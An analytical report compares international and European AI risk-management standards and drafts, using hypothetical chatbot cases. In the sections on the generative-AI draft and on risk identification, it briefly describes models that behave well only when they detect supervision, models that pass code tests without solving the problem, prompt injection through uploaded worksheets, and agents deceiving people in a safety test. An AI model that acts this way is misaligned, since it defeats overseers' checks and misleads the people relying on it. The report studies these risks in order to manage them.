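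For the assistant, the company would record its tolerance of 2%, the results of its tests, and the risks it can't measure, perhaps including customers' tendency to trust the assistant too much. It would then decide whether to launch, and give somebody the responsibility and the means to switch the assistant off. If a system presents unacceptable risks, NIST recommends that firms safely stop developing or using it until they can manage those risks, but again the firm decides what is unacceptable. NIST doesn't certify firms, so a firm can only declare that it follows the framework or promise a customer that it will.

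NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, is more specific. It names 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, and suggests about 200 actions. These include setting minimum performance thresholds and reviewing them when deciding whether to launch, checking the sources a system cites before and after launch, and reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning it or connecting it to a collection of documents. These suggestions come closer to answering the broadband company's questions than anything in the four ISO/IEC documents.

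The actions in AI 600-1 still leave the threshold to the company, and the one on reassessment does not clearly cover a supplier's update to a model already in use. The main framework has only a general outcome on monitoring pretrained models. AI 600-1 is as voluntary as the framework, so it suggests monitoring after release and, under certain conditions, outside assessors, although Ziosi and colleagues write that it requires them.

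NIST published AI 600-1 in July 2024 and is revising the main framework, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. In July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these deletions would help the company choose a test, and removing the references to misinformation could put the framework at odds with its own profile, AI 600-1, which treats false and misleading content as a risk. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, which may eventually matter to a broadband company.

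In September 2026 a presidential order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?*, so readers may find these documents under an unfamiliar heading. NIST's AI topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but the framework keeps its old name there.

### Where others have found gaps

SAC's 2024 proposal to ISO for a document on generative AI includes a gap analysis of 16 ISO and IEC documents, some of which were still drafts. The analysis is narrower than that number suggests. For ten of the documents, SAC says only that the new text will refer to them, in four cases "if applicable". One of those four is a guide to treating bias in classification and regression, and SAC does not say whether it applies to a system that writes text. For ISO/IEC 25059, SAC says only that the new document has a "different scope".

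According to SAC, ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources for generative AI, and it does not specify which consequences to look for or which factors affect their likelihood. SAC also finds that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for generative AI, and that no ISO standard identifies who is responsible for managing its risks.

The complaint about 23894 is partly right. SAC's outline for the new document lists eight objectives and marks six as already present in conventional AI, though with changes of detail or a larger impact. Only two are new: avoiding catastrophic threats from generated knowledge, and the accuracy of generated content. The broadband company had no heading for the accuracy of generated content when it entered the invented refund rule in its register.

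On responsibility, SAC overlooks the control in 42001 under which a firm allocates tasks among itself, its suppliers and its customers. But that control does not determine who should get which task, and SAC gives a good reason why this matters. Making a party responsible for a risk it cannot control wastes effort. For example, a model's developer has difficulty managing malicious users, whereas the firm that runs the service can see and close their accounts.

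SAC had an interest in finding gaps because a proposer has to justify a new project. It did not tick the box confirming that it had checked for overlap with existing projects, and it did not consider NIST's work. Three months after the proposal, NIST published the final version of AI 600-1, which covers many of the risks and measures that SAC had found missing, though it is not an ISO document.

Ziosi and colleagues cast a wider net. They argue that neither existing standards nor the safety practices of AI developers are enough on their own, and that some of those practices conflict with established risk management. For each of five stages, from planning to mitigation, they reviewed the literature and compared what established standards prescribe with what AI developers do. They then wrote down the questions that remained and named the people best placed to answer them. The result is a list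 of 39 open problems, which they sort into three types:

| Type of problem | Number | An example that affects the broadband company |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with established risk management | 18 | Where one firm's responsibility ends when many firms reuse the same model |
| Poor implementation despite agreement | 12 | How to make documentation reduce risk instead of only adding transparency |
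| Lack of scientific or technical consensus | 8 | How to design tests of ability that stay valid and give the same result when repeated |

(One problem has no label.) The types are useful because they call for different remedies. A committee cannot write a verifiable requirement for a valid test if researchers disagree about what makes a test valid. Where AI practice has drifted from established methods, the committee can try to adapt those methods. Better wording alone will do little for the problems of implementation. Templates for documenting models already exist, for example, but Ziosi and colleagues cite a study in which the sections on limitations and evaluation, which the broadband company would need, were among those that developers most often left empty.

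Some of the labels are debatable. The paper classes the question of how to account for foreseeable misuse as one of implementation, which by its own definition means that consensus exists, yet it describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature. The totals also do not measure how bad each area is. The paper warns that a stage with few listed problems may be one that people understand too poorly to ask good questions about. It deliberately proposes no solutions.

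*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), usually known as the Berkeley profile, keeps NIST's four functions and numbering and adds guidance under each heading for developers of large general-purpose models. Developers can also use it with ISO/IEC 23894, and the current version incorporates actions from AI 600-1.

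The profile turns several of NIST's broad outcomes into firmer steps, which its users should treat as a minimum. A firm meets NIST's outcome on risk tolerance once it has determined and documented its tolerance. Barrett and colleagues want the firm to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and to check all the other priority steps before each major decision to go ahead. Under the profile, developers should also use red teams to look for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, track important risks that they cannot yet measure, and record which controls they considered and why they chose the ones they did.

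For the broadband company, the most useful addition is the principle that an organisation should take on the risk management tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or much more of either than others in the supply chain. The supplier knows how it trained the model, so it should test for dangerous abilities. The company knows its refund policy, so it should test the model's answers about refunds. After an update, both would need to repeat some of their tests.

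This is a better answer than any in the official documents, but it still depends on judgement. The supplier and the company could each believe that the other is better placed to test how the model handles angry customers, and an auditor would have no rule for deciding who is right. The profile was also written by a group of researchers, national bodies have not voted on it, and it comes with no certification. The profile states that it does not contain all the guidance needed for applications in particular industries, and it lists agents as a subject for later versions.

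### The case for general standards

Much of this generality is deliberate. NIST describes its framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic" and wants it to adapt as the technology develops. On this view, a standard should set out a sound process for every organisation, and the people who know the product should identify its particular risks. A committee needs years to agree on a list of risks for one technology, and the technology will have changed by the time the list is published.

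Recent experience supports the worry that lists go out of date. SAC's list of April 2024 barely mentioned agents, and the technical specification that developed from the proposal was still a committee draft in June 2026. Ziosi and colleagues, who are critical of the current standards, also stress the value of first principles, because an organisation without them has to improvise whenever the technology changes.

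However, the general standards also contain lists, such as the risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894, some of which are specific to machine learning. These lists can become outdated even if they leave out language models, so standards bodies must decide where to put them and how often to revise them. NIST's arrangement has an advantage here, because it could publish a separate profile for generative AI 18 months after its main framework without reopening the framework. The drawback is that the profile has no formal international consensus behind it.

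The argument for generality is weakest on the questions that the broadband company started with, because they have little to do with language models in particular. A clause could require a firm to state the highest error rate it will accept, record how it measured the actual rate, and test again before putting a new version of a supplied model into use. Such a clause would have suited a loan-scoring system in 2015 as well as it suits a chatbot now. It would contain no list that could go out of date, and an auditor could check every part of it. Staying general is a good reason to leave hallucination out of 42001, but it does not justify leaving the company to guess whether a new model counts as a significant change.

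The table shows what each document covers, what it requires a firm to do and what the broadband company would still have to decide for itself.

| Document | Object | Obligation | Gap for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | Requirements, with certification available | No error rate or test; no definition of a significant change |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The process for managing AI risks | None; guidance | No objective for the truth of answers; no method for estimating how often they are false |
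| ISO/IEC 42005 | Effects on individuals and societies | None; guidance | No rule for deciding which harms are acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (under revision) | Properties that make up a system's quality | None on how well a system must perform | Headings for requirements, but no pass marks |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 (under revision) | AI risks in any organisation | None; voluntary | The firm sets its own tolerance and chooses its own tests |
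| NIST AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | None; voluntary | Thresholds without values; no clear action for a supplier's update |
| Berkeley profile | Risks of general-purpose models, mainly for their developers | None; voluntary, with a recommended minimum | A principle for dividing the testing, but no rule for settling disputes |

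## The ISO/IEC draft on risks of generative AI

SC 42, the committee behind the four ISO/IEC documents that the broadband company consulted, is also writing a Technical Specification on generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568, which SAC proposed in 2024. It is meant to give firms guidance on the objectives that generative AI can threaten, the sources of risk, the parties involved, and how to analyse, treat and control each risk. ISO and IEC have not published the committee draft, so outsiders have to judge the project by its June 2024 outline, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. Experts have had two years to rewrite the outline and may have corrected some of the faults described below.

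### From proposal to committee draft

SAC's proposal, dated 8 April 2024, named Qing An of the Chinese technology company Alibaba as project leader. Alibaba was already sorting the risks of generative AI by the stages of a system's life. *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (Deng, 2024), a presentation given in February 2024, divided the company's approach into model training, service launch, content generation and content dissemination.

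ISO/IEC put the proposal to a vote on 29 October 2024. The scope was the same and An was still project leader, but the ballot form listed SC 42 itself as the proposer. That suggests the committee had taken up the idea before the national bodies voted.

The plan allowed 24 months, with a committee draft in August 2025 and publication on 20 January 2027. ISO/IEC registered the project at the preparatory stage only on 21 July 2025, a month before the committee draft was due, and opened the ballot on that draft on 8 May 2026, the latest stage on public record. Publication in January looks unlikely. To meet that date, SC 42 would have had to open the remaining eight-week ballot by 25 November 2026, and on 24 November 王 and 曹 (2026) still described the document as a proposal in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, a report for China's state broadcaster.

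Little else about the project has visibly changed. In June 2026 ISO still gave its scope in the words of the outline.

### The eight objectives

The list of objectives matters because ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of effects on objectives. The drafters compared their eight objectives with those for conventional AI. They classed two as new, three as "refined" (the objective is the same but its details differ), and three as the same but with a "bigger impact".

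| Objective | Class | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophic threat from generated knowledge | New | Weapons information, hacking, mass-produced falsehoods, emotional manipulation, obscene content |
| Accuracy of generated content | New | Truth, and agreement with social values |
| Human autonomy | Refined | Systems that work as intended and stay under control |
| Privacy and copyright | Refined | Lawful training data; output that reveals no personal details and copies no protected work |
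| Security and resilience | Refined | Resistance to prompt injection and poisoned data |
| No "specification gaming" on the scale of society | Bigger impact | Abuse of users' trust, addiction, self-harm, dangerous recommendations |
| Transparency, explainability and accountability | Bigger impact | People know when they are dealing with AI; misleading content is marked and traceable |
| Fairness | Bigger impact | Diverse training data, unbiased output, benefits for all groups |

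Both "new" labels are defensible. A loan-scoring system cannot give users information about nerve agents, and its output contains no statements that can be true or false in the way a paragraph of advice can.

The names of the objectives are less helpful. The "Human autonomy" entry is about keeping control of the model, though the name suggests people's freedom to decide for themselves. One of its examples is auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the inputs it will later receive. For instance, a news chatbot might make its readers angrier and so get questions that are easier to answer in a way they like. "Specification gaming" here covers incitement and deception. The term normally means satisfying a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose, as OpenAI's boat did when it circled for points.

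The entry on catastrophic threats ranges from chemical weapons to obscene content, even though a firm would want a far stricter limit on chemical weapons. Manipulation of users falls under both this objective and specification gaming, so two departments could classify the same incident differently, one as a new kind of risk and the other as an old one.

Some of the wording does not meet ISO's drafting rules. The outline contains the clause "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its impact on ethics and morality". This assigns a duty to knowledge, which cannot consider anything, and no auditor could verify that somebody had considered an impact "fully". A usable clause would name a party and an action, such as requiring a provider to record which harmful uses it had assessed before release.

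### Risk sources through the life cycle

One table in the draft assigns 21 risk sources to eight stages taken from ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. A second table lists the parties for each group of risk sources. A foundation model is a large model that other firms adapt, and "AI provider" covers firms that offer platforms, services or products.

| Stage | Risk sources | Compared with conventional AI | Parties |
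|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Objectives that conflict with regulations and ethics | Bigger impact | All |
| | Unreasonable division of accountability | Refined | All |
| Design and development | Training data; data annotation | Refined, with bigger impact | Data provider; developers of the foundation model and the fine-tuned model |
| | Learning algorithm | Refined | The same |
| | Reinforcement learning with human feedback | **New** | The same |
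| Verification and validation | Test data; conduct of the tests | Same | AI developer, evaluator, auditor |
| Deployment | Insecure environment; unprotected model; vulnerabilities in the model | Same | AI provider, AI developer, system integrator |
| Operation and monitoring: input | User input; material fetched while the system runs | Refined | AI provider, data provider, AI customer |
| Operation and monitoring: output | Generated content | **New** | AI provider, regulators |
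| | Malicious use | Refined, with bigger impact | The same |
| | Lack of transparency and explainability | Bigger impact | The same |
| Continuous validation | Data poisoning | Bigger impact | Data provider, AI provider |
| Re-evaluation | Insufficient risk evaluation; inaccurate risk treatment | Same | AI developer, evaluator, auditor |
| Retirement | Careless disposal of data or model | Same | AI provider, AI developer, system integrator |

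The draft's arrangement by stages is useful because it makes a firm think about a system before it is built and after it is no longer used. The draft also lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately.

But four of the eight stages contain only sources marked "same", with no further description, so a firm would learn nothing specific to generative AI from them. No row covers a supplier replacing its model with a newer one, so the broadband company would still not know who has to test again. The draft also has no stage for what happens to content after it leaves the system, which is when a fake video does most of its damage. Alibaba's own scheme had such a stage, called "content dissemination".

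The list of parties is weaker than the list of sources. Its heading refers to stakeholders "responsible for risk addressing", but the table's title and ISO's current scope refer to those "facing the risks". These groups can be quite different. For example, patients face the risk of a false medical answer but can do very little about it, and the table does not list them.

The row for generated content lists the AI provider and regulators as the parties, but a voluntary ISO document cannot impose duties on regulators. The row omits the developer of the foundation model, although Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to how developers train and score their models.

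### The two sources marked as new

Reinforcement learning with human feedback starts with people comparing two answers to the same question. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose raters who cannot check a medical claim prefer a confident wrong answer to "ask your pharmacist" seven times out of ten. The reward model fits their choices by scoring the wrong answer about 0.85 higher, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.85)) is 0.70. The developer then trains the language model to score higher, and confident wrong answers become more common.

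The outline also describes a more serious problem, in which a model behaves differently depending on whether people are supervising it. To do this, the model has to detect some sign of supervision, such as a question that looks like a test, as well as exploit the raters' mistakes. The two problems call for different measures. Pharmacists who check a sample of answers will find the false ones, but if a model behaves well whenever it detects a check, the sample may look fine.

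Naming the source after one technique also makes the entry too narrow. Developers can train a model without human feedback, using rewards that a program computes, for example by running the model's code against a set of tests. The model can then learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

Generated content poses a new kind of risk because the output itself can cause harm. A language model writes text that nobody has reviewed, which may copy a protected work or state something false. A reader or another program then acts on it.

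The draft overstates the contrast between generative AI and older systems when it says that conventional AI "can simply fail to make a decision". An image classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a toaster as one or the other unless its designers have given it a way to decline. Large language models differ in that their errors are fluent statements and can concern almost any subject.

It is also odd to call generated content a source of risk, as it would be for the kettle firm to list spilled water alongside the long cord as a cause of accidents. Bad training data and badly designed rewards cause harm mostly through what the model writes, so the entry largely describes where other sources take effect.

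### A false medical answer, from objective to control

Suppose a clinic buys a chatbot from a software firm, which built it on another company's model. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot tells her she can, although the combination raises her risk of serious bleeding.

The objective is easy to find because accuracy requires generated content to be "truthful and correct". The answer is also a dangerous recommendation, and dangerous recommendations belong under specification gaming.

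Several sources are possible. The outline mentions hallucination under both generated content and data annotation, which means labelling examples for training. If the chatbot relied on an outdated leaflet in the clinic's files, the source would be material fetched while the system runs. The outline's examples for that entry are prompt injection and unauthorised use of copyrighted material, so a firm might not think of an old leaflet.

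Who is responsible depends on the source of the risk. The software firm, as AI provider, and regulators are responsible for risks from generated content, while the data provider and the model developers are responsible for those from annotation. The draft mentions the AI customer, here the clinic, only in connection with input, even though the clinic knows which of its patients take warfarin and could insist that a nurse handle every question about drugs.

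The next step is to assess the consequences and likelihood of inaccurate content, but the outline has only empty headings for both. All 16 such headings, two for each of the eight objectives, are empty, as are "Risk treatment" and "Risk addressing controls".

| Step | What the outline gives the software firm |
|---|---|
| Objective | Accuracy of generated content, with a short description |
| Risk source | Generated content; possibly data annotation or fetched material |
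| Responsible party | AI provider and regulators, or others if the source is different |
| Consequence | Heading only |
| Likelihood | Heading only |
| Treatment | Heading only |
| Controls | Heading only |

The firm would have a name for the risk and some idea of whom to contact, but no help in deciding how serious it is or what to do about it. To be useful, the likelihood section would have to list factors such as how often patients ask about drugs, how often the answers are wrong and whether anyone checks them before a patient acts on them.

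Empty headings are normal at this stage because ISO asks a proposer only for an outline. But the empty sections matter most to the case for the project, since SAC had faulted the existing standards for lacking this content. Whether TS 25568 improves on those standards depends almost entirely on text written since June 2024.

### Testing, and "mainstream social values"

The outline says only that test data and the conduct of tests are the same risk sources as in conventional AI. Unrepresentative data and careless work do spoil the results for any system. But the outline marks training data as changed because generative AI raises new copyright and privacy problems, and by that measure testing has changed at least as much. A tester can compare a loan score with a record of who repaid, but a paragraph of medical advice has no single correct version to compare it with, and the chatbot may write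 a different paragraph next time.

SC 42's other work also counts against the remark. In November 2024, two weeks after the vote on TS 25568 opened, the committee began a ballot on ISO/IEC's *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, which proposes how to measure the quality of these systems' output. According to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*, the committee's plenary meeting in April 2026 discussed a separate standard on methods for testing generative AI, proposed by two Singapore government agencies. If testing were the same, the committee would hardly need either document. The simplest correction would be for TS 25568 to refer to both.

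A deeper problem with the objective on accuracy is that its requirements can conflict. Content should be true, but it should also "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". ("Objective laws" is probably a literal translation of a Chinese phrase for the regularities of nature and society, not a reference to legislation.) In a country where most people distrust a vaccine, an accurate answer about its safety could fail to align with mainstream values, and the outline has no rule for deciding which requirement takes priority.

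It also conflicts with two other objectives in the outline. The fairness objective calls for content that suits "various preferences in society", and the one on catastrophic threats warns against "value lock-in", in which models keep repeating today's values and make them harder to revise. A model that always followed the mainstream would do badly on both.

China's domestic rules contain a similar idea. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of the national standard GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. Under its heading on accuracy, the standard requires providers to bring content closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard, and one of the individual drafters is named An Qing, which is also the name of the ISO project leader.

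CSET wrote in a note that the 2024 draft of that standard focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Its examples range from hate speech and defamation, which many governments restrict, to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. CSET was criticizing the domestic standard, and it would be unfair to extend that criticism to the whole ISO outline, most of which has no political slant. But it shows how a firm or a government could interpret "mainstream social values".

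Guide 51 also refers to the current values of society, but it uses them to help decide how much harm people will tolerate, not whether a statement is accurate. The draft could keep truth as one objective and move social values to another, where each country's law could define them.

### Supporters, critics and China's own version

The project's most prominent supporters are Chinese officials. According to 王 and 曹, China's market regulator told reporters in November 2026 that this was the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The regulator presented the document as a response to deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, and as support for a global consensus on managing risk. China also has nearly 400 experts registered in AI work at ISO and IEC who can push the project forward.

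SAC's proposal also makes the more commercial argument that small firms would gain a market for services such as auditing generative AI systems against standards. But if TS 25568 remains guidance, they could not audit anyone against it.

Published criticism of the draft is scarce, partly because national bodies send their comments to the committee and not to the public, but some reservations have come from people working on it. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes a December meeting of the Chinese mirror committee, which a European standards expert posted to China attended and wrote up. Drafters from Alibaba Cloud, who also contribute to the ISO text, proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They had borrowed the ISO framework, but one of them said that the ISO specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. The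 changes would be too large for the Chinese standard to count as even a modified adoption of the ISO document.

Most of the Chinese experts welcomed the proposal, and many wanted to publish before ISO and IEC did. There is a precedent in China's 2025 standard on assessing AI risk management. SESEC also reports that this standard drew on ISO/IEC 23894 to describe the process, but added its own risk levels and scoring and did not adopt the ISO/IEC standard itself.

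In *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026), Sun Wei, a senior official of the market regulator, says that China keeps its domestic and international standards compatible. They may be compatible in structure, but the Alibaba Cloud drafters' plan implies that the ISO text and its Chinese counterpart differ in the details. A company selling one chatbot in Shanghai and Singapore could therefore have to work with both documents.

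## Defining use, misuse and responsibility

A European draft standard, prEN 18228, has clauses for the steps that the outline of TS 25568 left empty. JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards, based the draft on product safety, so it begins with what the product is for.

### Why the purpose comes first

A firm that makes a kettle for boiling water in a kitchen can work out from that purpose who will handle it, how hot it will get and how often people will fill it. The firm can also recognise heating soup as misuse, and it knows what to test. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 text of prEN 18228, defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a system without a purpose cannot perform well or badly under this definition.

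Nobody can write such a statement for a large language model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats this as the difference between the most capable AI and conventional tools, which perform a specific task.

The European draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts when it can affect one of these. The draft excludes risks to the organisation, so insuring against claims would not reduce any risk it covers. Including fundamental rights helps to fill the gap that Guide 51 leaves over harms such as false accusations.

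The draft may still change. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission before the public enquiry. The German enquiry, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), closed on 11 November 2026. A company that follows the draft is not yet presumed to comply with the law.

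### A tutoring assistant, step by step

A hypothetical company sells a maths tutoring assistant that runs on another company's language model. The assistant is for pupils aged 11 to 14, and 20,000 of them use it. The table uses invented entries to show one risk at each step of the draft.

| Step | What the tutoring company might record |
|---|---|
| Acceptability criterion | No more than one badly handled conversation a year about abuse or self-harm |
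| Intended purpose | Explaining maths to pupils aged 11 to 14, in class and at home |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Copying answers; asking about other subjects; confiding in the assistant |
| Hazard | Bad advice in a reassuring tone |
| Risk scenario | A pupil mentions violence at home, and the assistant suggests waiting for things to calm down |
| Hazardous situation | The pupil relies on this advice, and no adult knows |
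| Risk estimation | 20 such conversations a year |
| Risk control | A separate program detects these messages and alerts a trained member of school staff |
| Residual risk | 0.8 such conversations a year |
| Overall residual risk | This risk together with all the others that remain, such as leaks of pupils' data |
| Post-market information | Reports from schools; checks on samples of conversations |

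The estimate assumes that one pupil in 50 confides something serious in the course of a year, and that the assistant handles 5% of these conversations badly:

20,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 20.

If the detection program catches 96% of the 20 conversations, 0.8 remain, which is within the criterion. The company counts conversations instead of injuries because it rarely learns what happened afterwards. The control can also create a new risk, for example if an alert reaches someone the pupil is afraid of.

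The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability but does not specify any acceptable level, so the figure of one a year is the company's own. (How to choose such a figure is a subject in itself, which the next section takes up.)

Under the draft, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertisements and sales materials. If the instructions mention only maths but the company advertises the assistant as "a friend who is always there", the company can hardly call it misuse when a pupil confides in the assistant.

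Misuse can be deliberate or accidental. Unlike misuse of a kettle, misuse of an AI system can also result from its interaction with other AI systems. For instance, a pupil might let an AI agent do the exercises set by a tutoring assistant, which would then set harder work even though the pupil has learned nothing.

### The model underneath

The developer of the language model could try to follow the same steps, although JTC 21 wrote the draft for AI systems rather than models. The draft's definition of a provider includes companies that develop general-purpose models, but its definition of intended purpose mentions only systems. It matters how far the developer can follow the steps, because the tutoring company depends on what the developer has done about risk.

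If the developer stated a broad purpose, such as producing text for any lawful task, advice on medicines, loans and divorce would all be intended uses, and the developer would have to analyse each one. Stating a narrower purpose, such as drafting and summarising, would not reduce the work. People would predictably still ask for advice, and the developer would have to analyse those same uses as predictable misuse.

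The attempt fails at estimation. The tutoring company knew how many pupils it had and could find out how often they confided in the assistant, but the developer doesn't know how many children use its customers' products. It can measure how often the model handles a serious conversation badly, but only under the conditions it tests, and each customer adds its own instructions and filters. It also can't set a single acceptability criterion, because a rate of invented facts that does no harm in a story-writing app would be far too high in a pharmacy.

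Steelmakers manage a similar problem well by stating how strong a beam is and leaving engineers to calculate whether it will hold, rather than listing every building that might contain it. A model developer could likewise publish its test results and leave the risk assessment to whoever builds the product. This is sensible for many ordinary errors, but the comparison is weak in two respects. First, a model's error rate on one kind of question may be a poor guide to its error rate on another, whereas a beam is equally strong in any building. Second, a criminal seeking help with a cyberattack can use the developer's own chat service, where no other company will assess the risk.

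The developer therefore needs a substitute for a purpose, and the most detailed one is a list of capabilities. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, covers the most advanced models. The chapter lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of risk, including manipulating people and using software tools, and ten propensities, such as hallucination and discriminatory bias. A further 13 sources concern the model's configuration and surroundings, including its release strategy, number of users and level of human oversight.

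Such a list helps a developer work out what a model could do, but not who will ask it to do those things or how often. The chapter also covers only systemic risks, which can spread widely through society, so a developer could follow it faithfully without ever considering how the model might mishandle a single conversation with a child.

Developers know more about their access channels. The same model may be available through a public chat app, a paid connection for other companies' software, downloadable weights and a restricted programme for vetted users. Each channel has its own users, filters and records. For example, a biologist in a vetted programme may get answers that are unavailable in the public app. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have largely focused on standard release and that such trusted access programmes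 get less consistent attention. Still, a channel is a rough guide to use, since the tutoring assistant and a pharmacy's chatbot could use the same paid connection.

Classes of use, such as conversations with children or health advice, are the closest thing a large language model has to a purpose. The Code commits developers to describing a model's past and expected uses, and to explaining the developers' assumptions about the products it will be built into. Usage records are a good starting point, but they cannot include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

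A developer could combine these substitutes. For the paid connection and conversations with children, it might record which tendencies it tested and that it tested them without any customer's filter. The tutoring company could then see which results applied to its own product, and an auditor could check that the record existed.

### Ways of finding risks

Catalogues are the quickest way to start. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists sources of risk in general-purpose AI, from training data to effects on society, along with measures against them. The catalogue is in the public domain so that committees can copy it into standards. It describes each risk source and measure without advising when to use the measures, and it labels those that are still experimental.

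The catalogue works as a checklist because the main danger at this stage is overlooking something, which even experienced specialists do. Gipiškis and colleagues warn against treating their list, or any list derived from it, as exhaustive. They do not rank the risks. The chapter on agents covers deception, but the catalogue dates from October 2024, almost two years before the AISI test in which agents acted against real people.

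For the tutoring company, a checklist could be the only method that identifies the risk of hidden instructions in a worksheet a pupil uploads, because few teachers would think of it. But no general checklist would include the fact that the company's alerts about violence at home go to an email account the pupil's parents can read. To notice this, somebody has to trace each step from the pupil's message to the person who opens the alert.

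For scenario analysis, the Code commits developers to writing appropriate scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified, and lets them decide how many to write and in how much detail. Because these scenarios start from identified risks, they cannot make up for a risk that was missed. People also tend to imagine variations on what they have already seen, as AISI did when it wrote its test instructions with earlier models in mind.

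Misuse is particularly hard to anticipate. Ziosi and colleagues explain that what a general-purpose system can do depends on the prompt, its tools and the other systems around it. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

The people affected may already know about misuse. For example, pupils could tell the company that they get the assistant to insult classmates by disguising the insults as maths problems. The Code lists surveys and community consultation, including among vulnerable groups, as examples of ways to gather information, but a developer may choose other methods. Consultation also misses problems that individuals cannot see. If the assistant gave girls easier exercises than boys, no pupil would notice, because each one sees only their own. The developer of the bare model would struggle to know whom to consult, since its model could affect almost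 anyone.

Because these methods miss different things, a standard could reasonably require a company to use more than one and record the results of each.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

Several companies usually stand between the training data and the person who reads an answer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides them into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. TS 25568's stakeholder table also includes data suppliers. One company can have several of these roles.

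| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The choice and labelling of examples | What the buyer will train with them |
| Model developer | The original training and tests; access to the model | Later changes and most uses |
| Fine-tuner | The additional training | The original training data; who will use the product |
| Integrator | The product's purpose, instructions and filters | How fine-tuning changed the model |
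| Deployer | Who uses the product, and under what supervision | Almost everything inside it |

In the draft European standard, the provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Here that is the tutoring company, as integrator, and it would have to carry out the whole process. A deployer or another third party can also count as a provider in certain circumstances.

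Suppose the tutoring company wants a warmer assistant and hires a specialist to fine-tune the model. The specialist buys 6,000 tutoring dialogues from a supplier that had removed every dialogue in which the tutor declined to answer, because earlier customers found refusals unhelpful. The tutoring company builds the new version into its assistant, and a school gives the assistant to its pupils. A 13-year-old asks for a diet that works quickly. The original model would have told her to talk to a doctor or another adult, but the new version gives her a plan with far too little food for a growing child. She follows it and becomes ill.

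The case is invented but plausible, since Jan Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects with the same number of examples.

The fine-tuner had the best chance of noticing the change, because it had both versions and could have tested them with the same questions. To choose good questions, it needed the developer's safety tests, a note from the data supplier about the missing refusals, and confirmation from the tutoring company that the users were children. If it thought it was building a tutor for adults, it may not have tested questions about diets.

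The tutoring company could have prevented the answer without knowing its cause, by adding a filter that restricted the assistant to maths. But it had seen only the developer's test results, which were good and were for a model the company no longer used.

The developer's options depended on how the specialist accessed the model. If the fine-tuning ran on the developer's servers, the developer could have tested the new version before handing it over. If the specialist downloaded the weights, the developer did not know the new version existed and could only have published its tests and a warning beforehand. The school could supervise pupils and, if it knew whom to tell, report the incident, but it had no practical way to discover that the model no longer gave cautious answers.

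Barrett and colleagues would give each task to whoever has the information or ability to do it. The ability criterion points to the fine-tuner. But the fine-tuner didn't know something the tutoring company knew, and could have found out something the company didn't know. Dividing the tasks would not have protected the pupil unless somebody also had a duty to pass on information.

EU rules impose this duty mainly on developers. The Partnership on AI notes that developers of all general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on their models and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission supplies a form for this documentation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers have this duty because so many products depend on their models, which gives them a "particular responsibility" to make sure that companies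 fine-tuning or integrating the models understand them well.

Less information has to pass from downstream companies back to model developers. In the Future of Life Institute text of the Code, developers of the most advanced models commit to tell downstream companies about channels for reporting serious incidents. These channels would help only after harm had occurred, such as the pupil's illness. Agreements to share information earlier appear in a recital, an introductory statement of principle, rather than in the commitments.

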